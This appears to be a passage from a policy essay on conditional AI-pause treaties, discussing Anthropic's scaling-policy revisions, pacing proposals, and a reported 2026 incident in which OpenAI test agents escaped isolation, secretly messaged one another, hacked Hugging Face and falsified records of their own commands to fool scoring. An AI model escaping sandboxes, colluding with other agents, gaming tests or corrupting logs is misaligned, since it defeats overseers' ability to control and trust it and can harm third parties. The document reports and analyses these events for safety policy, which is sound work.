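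Most of the early changes were small and came with sensible explanations. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had not designed some tests to establish the sixfold margin. The new version of the policy allowed more time and dropped the margin. Anthropic reasonably explained that rushing made tests worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin with confidence, but in each case the company had missed its own requirement and then relaxed it. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) presented the new version as more flexible, with the central commitment intact.

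Version 3.0 removed that commitment in its general form. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company now promises to delay development only for "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or that have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The promise covers two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
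- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's policy does not require it to delay in a close race with a careless rival, the situation pause advocates worry about most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. It argues that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

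Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite responded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee granted that the policy had given a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of that piece objected that the policy was clearly worded as unconditional.

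The policy did contain an escape clause, which Campos attacked in 2023. He called it the "white knight clause" because it lets a company that considers itself good race ahead of those it considers bad, and he observed that every company considers itself good. But most people read policies less closely than he did, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened by describing a "public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research institute GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

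Version 3.0 also includes some of the changes Campos had asked for. He wanted companies to separate what they would do alone from what would be enough to keep people safe, and to promise the stricter measures if their competitors were bound too. Anthropic now makes that separation and has adopted a limited version of the conditional promise. It commits to less than it did under the previous policy, but is more honest about how little one company can promise.

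### A trigger that was hard to read

Besides competition, Anthropic said that its capability thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which left the risk unclear for the reason Righetti gave. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to clarify the risk, but the results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

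In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research and development, but said that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it liked.

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI's American branch, had predicted this kind of trouble in a 2024 interview with The Inside View, *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. She called it ridiculous to think that anyone will know how far AI development can go before it becomes too dangerous, because people who knew that would already have solved much of the problem. In her view, building a model and then testing it is still development, since developers have to build the model before they know whether it is safe. She was criticizing the idea of timing a pause in general, so her objection applies almost unchanged to a conditional treaty.

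Anthropic's response to the ambiguous evidence counts partly against her argument. It applied ASL-3 safeguards without being sure that its models needed them, so a trigger can work without conclusive proof, at least when the precaution is affordable. Anthropic says these safeguards came at reasonable cost. But it has not shown that equally uncertain evidence would lead it to give up training, and it changed the policy before it reached the levels where it expected compliance to become very hard.

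The revisions also suggest a risk in triggers that nobody can change. In 2023 Anthropic treated early signs that a model could copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter safeguards. A year later it decided that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not require them. If that was right, a treaty with the same trigger would have produced a false alarm, and its parties would have had to renegotiate it.

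### Amodei's "Race to the Top"

Anthropic's policy was part of a wider strategy that Amodei calls the "Race to the Top". Anthropic is supposed to show that a responsible practice is workable, and competition then pushes other companies to copy it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits who joined because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

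He admits to a "real tension" in the strategy. A company that leads has more influence on the others but also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz's response in December, argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into two races, one towards better practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks this is a poor trade because he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate". He also points to Amodei's admission that the strategy works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead.

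That admission considerably weakens the case for staying in front. Amodei can reply that the leader has more influence, but he would need some idea of how much more, and of how much the leader accelerates everyone else. Neither he nor Mowshowitz offers an estimate. The spread of if-then frameworks in 2023 is decent evidence that companies copy each other's precautions, but they can copy a retreat just as easily. After version 3.0, some observers asked why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not.

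The promise to pause probably did not cause much of the racing. Amodei already had his reasons for building frontier models when he helped found Anthropic, well before the company had a scaling policy. If racing had been acceptable only because of the promise, withdrawing it should have made racing harder, but Anthropic went on training more capable models. A more modest version of the charge is more plausible, namely that the promise gave a company that meant to keep building a respectable answer to the question of when it would stop. In November 2026 Amodei still called a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he now wants laws that slow development. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince it.

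### What carries over to a treaty

Proponents of a conditional treaty can also use much of this story, since a treaty binding every frontier developer would remove Anthropic's main reason for giving up its general promise. The second case in which Anthropic still promises to delay resembles such a treaty on a small, private scale, since it applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful too.

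The charge of legitimizing the race also applies to conditional treaties, though in a changed form. People would probably find an agreement between governments more reassuring than a company's policy, so a weak treaty could do more to quiet demands for a pause. In return, the public would at least get inspections from the first day. But a treaty could also add a motive to race that Anthropic's policy did not. Because a halt would freeze all developers roughly where they stood, each country would want to be ahead when the halt began.

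Hubinger's observation about future burdens applies to states as well. Governments may agree to a conditional halt because it seems far away, then find it too burdensome when the trigger gets close. A state cannot rewrite a treaty alone, but it can often withdraw, as the United States did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 after giving six months' notice. Withdrawal at least gives the other parties a public warning, whereas few people outside AI safety noticed when Anthropic changed the interval between its tests.

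States could also weaken the obligation without amending the treaty's text. Scholefield and colleagues' provisions would let the AI safety institutes revise the treaty's thresholds, much as Anthropic revised its own. If each institute mainly judged its own country's models, the American and Chinese institutes could both keep finding that those models fell just short of the trigger, and neither government would have broken the treaty. If the evidence were as ambiguous as Anthropic's, it would be hard to prove bad faith by either institute.

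The parties could reduce this danger by requiring both institutes to approve any change to the tests and any decision to clear a model near the trigger. Pause advocates should welcome such a rule, but opponents of regulation would have good reason to dislike it, because each government could delay the other's AI industry by withholding its institute's approval.

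## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and whether warnings come in time

In July 2026, AI models escaped from a test at OpenAI and hacked Hugging Face. This was probably the closest any public event had come to the kind of sign that would trigger a conditional treaty, so it is a good test of the objection that the sign will come too late. A warning can fail because no sign appears, because people dispute what the sign means, or because they accept it too late to act.

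### The "no fire alarm" argument

The best-known version of the objection comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He starts from a 1968 experiment in which students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students reacted 75% of the time when they were alone, but 10% of the time when they sat with two actors pretending not to care. Yudkowsky thinks people in this position fear looking foolish more than they fear the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

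He argued that AI will never provide such an alarm, because every sign will be open to argument. Even leading experts can be wrong about how close a breakthrough is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw one.

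Yudkowsky was criticizing people who wanted to delay AI safety research. His argument applies only partly to a conditional treaty, because such a treaty is an attempt to create the missing alarm. Governments would agree in advance which sign counts, so nobody would look foolish for reacting to it. A reader of the essay similarly suggested picking a "semi-arbitrary advance" in AI and training people to respond to it, much as schools hold fire drills. But no agreement can guarantee that the chosen sign will appear before the danger.

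Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares returned to the subject in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They observe that AI models had already lied and tried to escape, but rarely and in contrived laboratory tests, and that people had mostly been unconcerned. They argue that an AI capable of taking over would not make clumsy mistakes first. Any visible disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and developers could blame it on misuse or say that smarter AI was the solution. They compare this to COVID, which might have started with a laboratory leak but did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous.

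Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a warning shot helps only people who have prepared for one. Proponents of a conditional treaty could cite this in its favor, since accepting a duty in advance is a form of preparation, but the two want governments to halt AI development now. Their case depends partly on how AI behaves before it becomes superhuman, a question that a review in Lawfare says they leave open. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, there could be usable warning signs along the way.

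### What the agents did

The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI published its own account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on the same day in August as theirs.

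OpenAI was running a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. Each AI agent, a copy of a model working by itself on a task, had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. Agents that got stuck found a way to leave messages for one another on a shared internal system, and then found a way onto the internet. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

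They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scoring, not to get the answers. They had quickly worked out how to produce the hidden text without solving the tasks, but they expected the scoring software to check how they had got it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

The agents also experimented with falsifying the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. These were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scoring software rather than people. Some agents refused to take part in the attack and called it unethical.

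Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately. In her essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she compared the incident with models' cheating six months earlier and wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This was a personal impression, but she had seen far more of the evidence than most commentators.

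### More than seven weeks from sighting to alert

Warning signs appeared well before July. According to OpenAI, an agent left the first message for other agents on May 12, and another agent reached the internet on May 26. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behavior in late May. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response did not know about the messaging or did not understand why it mattered. They repaired the system and restarted the tests, and by July 8 the agents were exchanging messages again.

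Hugging Face detected the break-in before OpenAI did and disclosed it on July 16. It suspected an autonomous AI agent, but The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company did not learn whose agent it was until the following week. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19 and concerned its own network, which the agents had continued to attack. OpenAI connected the two intrusions on July 20 and admitted its role the next day.

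The people who saw the warning sign failed to get it to those who could act. OpenAI already had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Other incidents gave less warning. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found three escapes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. Two of the affected companies had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes a similar case that OpenAI was slow to disclose. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting such behavior.

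Cotra worries that the next warning will be harder to see, because agents that set out to fool human investigators could hide their actions better than the agents in this incident did, and companies could conceal what they find. She is not sure anyone will get such a clear warning again before it is too late.

### A sign that people read differently

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and accepted that current models make loss-of-control incidents possible. The AI policy publication Transformer called it "a textbook case of misalignment and loss of control". But Tech Policy Press' *The Real Lesson of OpenAI's Rogue Agent Isn't Alignment* treated it as an internet security problem that companies would have to solve together. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that "rogue" was a fair word for behavior so far from what OpenAI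 intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed its own malicious goals.

A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* thought that catching a model clearly subverting security measures would be a convincing enough warning, since it would prove the model both capable and misaligned. The Hugging Face agents came close to that description, but people could still disagree about the incident because the agents were trying to pass a test rather than to escape human control, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced their safeguards.

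Yudkowsky was therefore right that people would dispute the warning sign, but most of these commentators agreed that something serious had happened and disagreed only about the remedy. If the main fault was poor isolation, OpenAI could fix it with better security, and a treaty that halted training in response would have acted on a false alarm. Better security would only delay similar incidents if the main fault was the agents' readiness to cheat. This second view has more support among people who study such systems. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that researchers did not expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

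### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. In this stage of training, models learn from scored attempts at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might have "Critical" hacking abilities.

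The finding about Astra triggered an if-then commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to Anthropic's scaling policy, had committed the company to pausing development at the Critical level, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote on August 7 that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Because of this uncertainty, it tightened its safeguards before it had proof.

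But the incident was probably the main cause of the two-week pause. OpenAI described the pause in the past tense on August 18, so if it had ended by then, it began by August 4, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. A later post, *Path to Astra*, also says that the pause followed the incident and that OpenAI used it to make its training systems more secure. Some doubt remains because OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to Hugging Face and, according to Shepparton News, did not answer questions about when the two weeks began. OpenAI held back its largest training run for longer and restarted it on August 28.

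The second pause resulted from a single incident on September 20, when an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's conditions for resuming, which were to confirm that it had closed the gap and to attack its own defenses in further tests. OpenAI later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that the pause ended on October 1.

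Opponents of regulation can take some comfort in the fact that both pauses ended within weeks. Pause advocates can answer that OpenAI wrote the conditions for resuming and decided that it had met them.

### Whether the incident would have met a treaty's trigger

Whether the incident would have triggered a conditional treaty depends on how the treaty defines its trigger. OpenAI stopped the tests once it understood what was happening, so people could still restrain the models, and loss of control in the strict sense did not occur. The Existential Risk Observatory's proposal would have left AI safety institutes to decide whether the models had come too close to loss of control. A trigger based on early indicators, such as the attempts to manipulate tests that Wagman lists for her pact, would very probably have applied. A trigger based on hacking ability might have applied to Astra in August,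 but OpenAI says Astra had no part in the attack.

A trigger body also probably would not have known about the incident in time to issue a warning. The American institute would presumably have been responsible, but the evidence was on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI itself had not understood it. Auditors arriving at fixed intervals could easily have missed the attack, since the agents found their first working Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and most of the activity was over by July 13. The public disclosure on July 16 did not name a developer. An incident monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, recorded the event, but *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

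The METR and Redwood investigation is the closest thing to an independent finding, and it shows how far a company can control what outsiders learn. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators say that, apart from exceptions they marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They concentrated on the week starting July 7 and did not cover the incidents during training in May and June. Their report came out five weeks after OpenAI admitted its role. It explains what the agents did and why, but does not assess whether the remaining risk was acceptable, which a trigger body would have to decide.

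One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after accidents, required by law if necessary. A treaty would need at least that access and a duty to report incidents within days. Without them, the trigger body would have learned about the attack from the news.

### The limits of tests as triggers

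Most triggers rely on tests, and experience in 2026 gave little reason to trust a good result. Britain's institute had already said that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

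Safety cases have similar limits. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI had a safety case for the training run that went wrong in September, but it rested on the assumption that the model could not reach the live internet. A trigger body that read the safety case in August might well have approved it.

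Results also depend heavily on test conditions. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software of the public ChatGPT product. An institute that tested only the public version could have missed almost all of this behavior. To catch it, the institute would have to test models under the conditions developers use internally.

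Even then, someone has to interpret what the model does. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its models, took two unauthorized actions when Britain's institute ran its own hacking test. The institute said that it had not told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet, and that this might have contributed.

The ExploitGym agents knew they were in a test, since some had read the paper describing it and many planned around how they expected it to be scored. Knowing this made them behave worse, whereas the usual fear is that models that recognize a test will behave well until it is over. The incident is good evidence that models can put great effort into corrupting the records testers rely on, but it is not evidence that they hide dangerous abilities from testers.

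### How much lead time a halt needs

Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the most specific public estimate of how soon a similar incident could be much worse. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as the ones at OpenAI but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought it could perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Cotra thought that within six months, agents would probably be able to keep copies of themselves running secretly inside an AI company. She considered it a plausible next step for them to take over the company, and later much more, but did not predict that this would happen in the same six months.

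Neither showed a calculation, and Amodei has his own reasons for wanting all developers to slow down together. But if they are even roughly right, how quickly a trigger body acts matters a great deal.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that after the first sign, the trigger body needs two months to test the model, governments need three months to decide, and enforcement takes one month, so a halt takes six months in total. If the treaty set its trigger 12 months ahead of the danger, based on the speed of research at the time, the halt would come with six months to spare. But if AI then doubles the speed of research, developers make those 12 months of progress in six, which leaves no time to spare. In general, the halt comes in time only if the trigger's original lead time, divided by the factor by which research has sped up, is at least as long as the halt takes.

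| Illustrative case | Margin before danger | Time needed to halt | Time to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research continues at its original speed | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| AI doubles the speed of research | 6 months | 6 months | None |
| Speed doubles, and nobody recognizes the sign for 2 months | 6 months | 8 months | 2 months too late |
| Speed doubles, but governments decide in 1 month | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months |

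The two-month delay in the third row is close to the one at OpenAI, where more than seven weeks passed between the first sighting and the alert. Faster AI could also shorten the tests, but it would probably do less to speed up negotiations between Washington and Beijing. In this illustration, a trigger body that had started work the day Amodei published his essay would have achieved a halt in March 2027, at the start of his range.

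### What proponents can reply

Proponents can answer that the treaty should rely on earlier indicators, and the incident had some. OpenAI later found that complex cheating and unauthorized messaging had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible for it. The company admits that some early signals should have led to a faster response. METR wants companies to keep systematic records of such behavior and investigate the most serious cases in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

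But METR had also documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. A treaty that halted training after each one would rarely let it continue, and false alarms also do harm. Early indicators would probably work better if they triggered a compulsory investigation rather than a halt. An investigation would have helped in May, when the main problem was that nobody with authority was looking.

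Proponents also hope that incidents will create the political will to act. In response to this one, OpenAI paused training and said it would advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. American lawmakers also stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Lieu's website. But Anthropic said that its guardrails made a pause like OpenAI's unnecessary, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) said of both companies in August that "neither is stopping".

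*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that a warning's effect depends mostly on what people have worked out beforehand, and that earlier warnings failed because experts could not agree on what was happening. The incident fits this argument fairly well. OpenAI had a policy and technical staff ready, and it acted within weeks. Governments had not committed in advance to a halt, and they mostly talked. Proponents of conditional treaties can fairly argue that this is why a treaty should exist before the next incident. Pause advocates can just as fairly argue that it is risky to rely on a later warning if the clearest one so far did not produce a treaty.

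The strongest reply is that parties can prepare halts in advance, although the first real trial of this approach went badly. In September, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown system failed. The model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI has since built a central system, described in *Control Room*, that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A treaty could require every frontier developer to have such a system and test it regularly.

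This would shorten enforcement, but in the illustration the decision takes three times as long as enforcement. OpenAI now has a rule for the decision too. If its staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity and then investigate. A treaty could treat a serious incident the same way, with a provisional halt that begins at once and lapses after a fixed time unless the trigger body confirms it. Testing and deliberation would no longer use up the lead time, though developers would sometimes have to stop for months over a model that turned out to be harmless.

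## The 2026 plans to slow frontier AI: triggers or limits now

Around the end of July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the speed of automated AI development. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability arrives, in one country or worldwide.

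A pacing rule can take effect immediately or, like a conditional treaty, only after a sign of danger. People who agree that AI is moving too fast have argued about this choice. Most of their proposals concern American companies and law, so their criticisms of each other apply only partly to a treaty.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei's September essay, which he wrote partly in response to the Hugging Face attack, set out three steps. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their work, similar to what an employee has. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult. Third, democratic governments would coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, which is the only step that could lead to a treaty with China. Anthropic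 committed itself only to the first step.

Amodei wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and he wants outsiders to confirm that they have. He wrote that this pacing does not mean halting training. Besides the attack, he worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR has since found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026).

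His November essay proposed five principles for a federal law:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed organizations test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company takes in embedded evaluators with employee-like access.
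4. After a company trains a significantly more capable model, it waits before using that model to improve future ones. The wait is 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency can make it much longer.
5. The law slows the frontier itself, either by limiting the computing power that companies spend on AI research or by blocking models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that Amodei is open to both versions of the fifth principle but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to build safer technology. He suggested that Congress could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted. The center would effectively be a trigger body, although its authority would be limited to the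 United States.

In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described a government power to block deployment. Amodei's later version also covers training and internal use, which is an improvement because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal test.

### Which rules wait for a finding

Only some of these rules are conditional in the way a conditional treaty is.

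| Measure | What activates it | What Anthropic does already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments, outside tests and embedded evaluators | Nothing beyond the existence of a new frontier model | Staff from METR, SecureBio and Accenture work inside the company |
| Waiting period | A model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones | Waits 14 days, as an experiment |
| Power to block a model | A finding that the risk is unacceptable or the safeguards are too weak | Has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve |
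| Limit on computing power for research | Nothing | Has not announced one |

The waiting period is an odd case because somebody has to decide whether a model is significantly more capable, but nobody has to show that it is dangerous, and the wait ends on a known date whatever the test results. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes how a law could specify this. A developer would file a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and could use the model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days had passed. The number would start at 10 and could rise to 90. An auditor could release a model early in an emergency, for example if it were needed to counter another model that was already causing damage.

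annawang would let the developer go on training during the wait. If the rule also blocked the next version, developers would submit fewer versions for testing. Her design also contains a penalty for a developer that says a model is not covered and later finds that it is, because the capability threshold is the part that a company can most easily dispute.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that is easier to measure. It uses pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). AI companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

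This partly answers Dean Ball's question about which metric an agreement would use. But loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, which could make a model much more dangerous without bringing it any closer to the limit. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but thinks loss has several drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The milestone would also need a measure, and understanding is harder to measure than loss.

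### The case against waiting for a safety case

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects to the kind of rule Amodei prefers. He wrote the piece for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. Under the rule he criticizes, a company needs a convincing safety case before it deploys a model. If outside auditors are not convinced, the company halts development until it has addressed their concerns.

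Westover first supposes that auditors have a magic box that reveals whether deploying a given model would do direct harm. He thinks relying on it would still be a mistake, partly because of the risk of theft. A company that comes close to building a very dangerous model has the recipe for one, and a foreign government could steal and use that recipe even if the company never deploys anything. Westover admits that this does not obviously justify pausing now, since more capable models might help companies secure their systems. But a rule based only on deployment does not account for security.

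Westover gives another reason by comparing the rule to driving towards a cliff with a plan to brake near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should brake earlier, because the brakes may work less well than expected.

He also thinks that waiting makes international coordination harder. A company's promise to stop once things get dangerous is hard to believe, whereas a company that slows down now makes a visible sacrifice. A future pause also has no set date, so it could surprise governments and leave them too little time to reach an agreement. Finally, the rule would discourage companies from releasing models or testing them on tasks where they might misbehave, so the public could know less about what frontier AI can do.

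Westover argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would so have to rely on unprincipled judgments while under heavy pressure to let development continue. He expects the result to be a form of safetywashing or regulatory capture, in which companies carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". His two smaller objections are that a common standard for safety cases would be hard to write, which leaves room for favoritism between companies, and that the rule might pause AI for too long, which could delay its benefits or let an adversary build powerful AI first.

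Pause advocates and opponents of regulation could each use part of this list. The two parts are compatible, because people without a reliable method can err in either direction. But Westover clearly thinks that approving dangerous models is the more likely mistake. Grace would agree about the priorities. She compares people who fear that a halt would never end to someone on fire who won't let the flames be put out for fear of never being warm again.

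The objection about stopping distance applies almost unchanged to a conditional treaty. The objection about judgment does too, at least if the treaty requires safety cases. The theft objection is weaker against the Existential Risk Observatory's version, in which auditors check each developer's security during development. An institute could count a weak security audit result as part of the model's risk.

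The objection about coordination becomes partly an argument for a treaty, since governments would settle the terms before the emergency. But they would still have to trust each other, and under a purely conditional treaty neither the United States nor China would have stopped anything yet to show that it was serious.

Anthropic has already provided a small example of a developer meeting a threshold without stopping. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, notes that the second essay came weeks after the company said it had met its own threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up its research. Anthropic's current policy does not treat meeting this threshold as enough reason to halt, and the research continued.

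### Caps on computation for research

As a stopgap, the AI Futures Project wants American law to slow AI research now, without waiting for a finding about any model. Westover lists several options. The law could bar companies from using models less than six months old for AI research, or from using any model made after January 2026. It could also cap the computing power they use for such research at zero, or at 10% of all the computing power they were using at the end of 2026.

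*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how a cap could work. A company would log every job on its chips, classify each by whether it makes AI more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. In the paper's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19% and raises the share for serving customers from 19% to 51%. The rest goes to uses such as safety research and filters against misuse.

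The cap requires someone to decide which jobs count as capabilities research, rather than how dangerous a model is. Larsen and Dean concede that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also makes AI safer, so a strict auditor could restrict some useful safety research. The cap is still probably the easier rule to enforce, because an auditor can examine what a chip was used for but not what a model would do if it had the chance to escape.

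Opponents of regulation would object that a cap does some damage from the first day, even if the danger never comes. But it does less damage than a halt, because customers could get more computing power than before, companies could keep earning money, and nobody would have to restart an abandoned industry.

Some people who reject a pause find this kind of restraint easier to accept. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position, but thinks pacing is different because society could speed up or slow down as its defenses allow. He complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, and he expects opponents to misrepresent what its supporters want until somebody defines it.

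### How much time the measures would buy

In his first essay, Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time to advance alignment. His own measures seem to provide much less time.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated the delays with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to estimate how long a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence.

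| Measure | Estimated delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months for full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| Waiting period of 60 days | 126 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks for AI research, and 4 weeks for white-collar work | Lifland |
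| Waiting period of 14 days | 37 days for superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| Delay of one pretraining run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year for the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself | Larsen and Dean |

The waiting periods do little because research continues during them. If a company trains a better model every month, a 60-day wait means its researchers always work with the model from two months ago, which is only slightly worse than the newest one. The lag probably matters more once progress becomes very fast, because models then improve more in two months. This may be why the estimated delay grows for the later milestones.

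Delaying a single pretraining run has even less effect, because the company keeps improving its methods in the meantime and can use the improvements when the run begins. Lifland thinks his model underestimates this effect, but only slightly.

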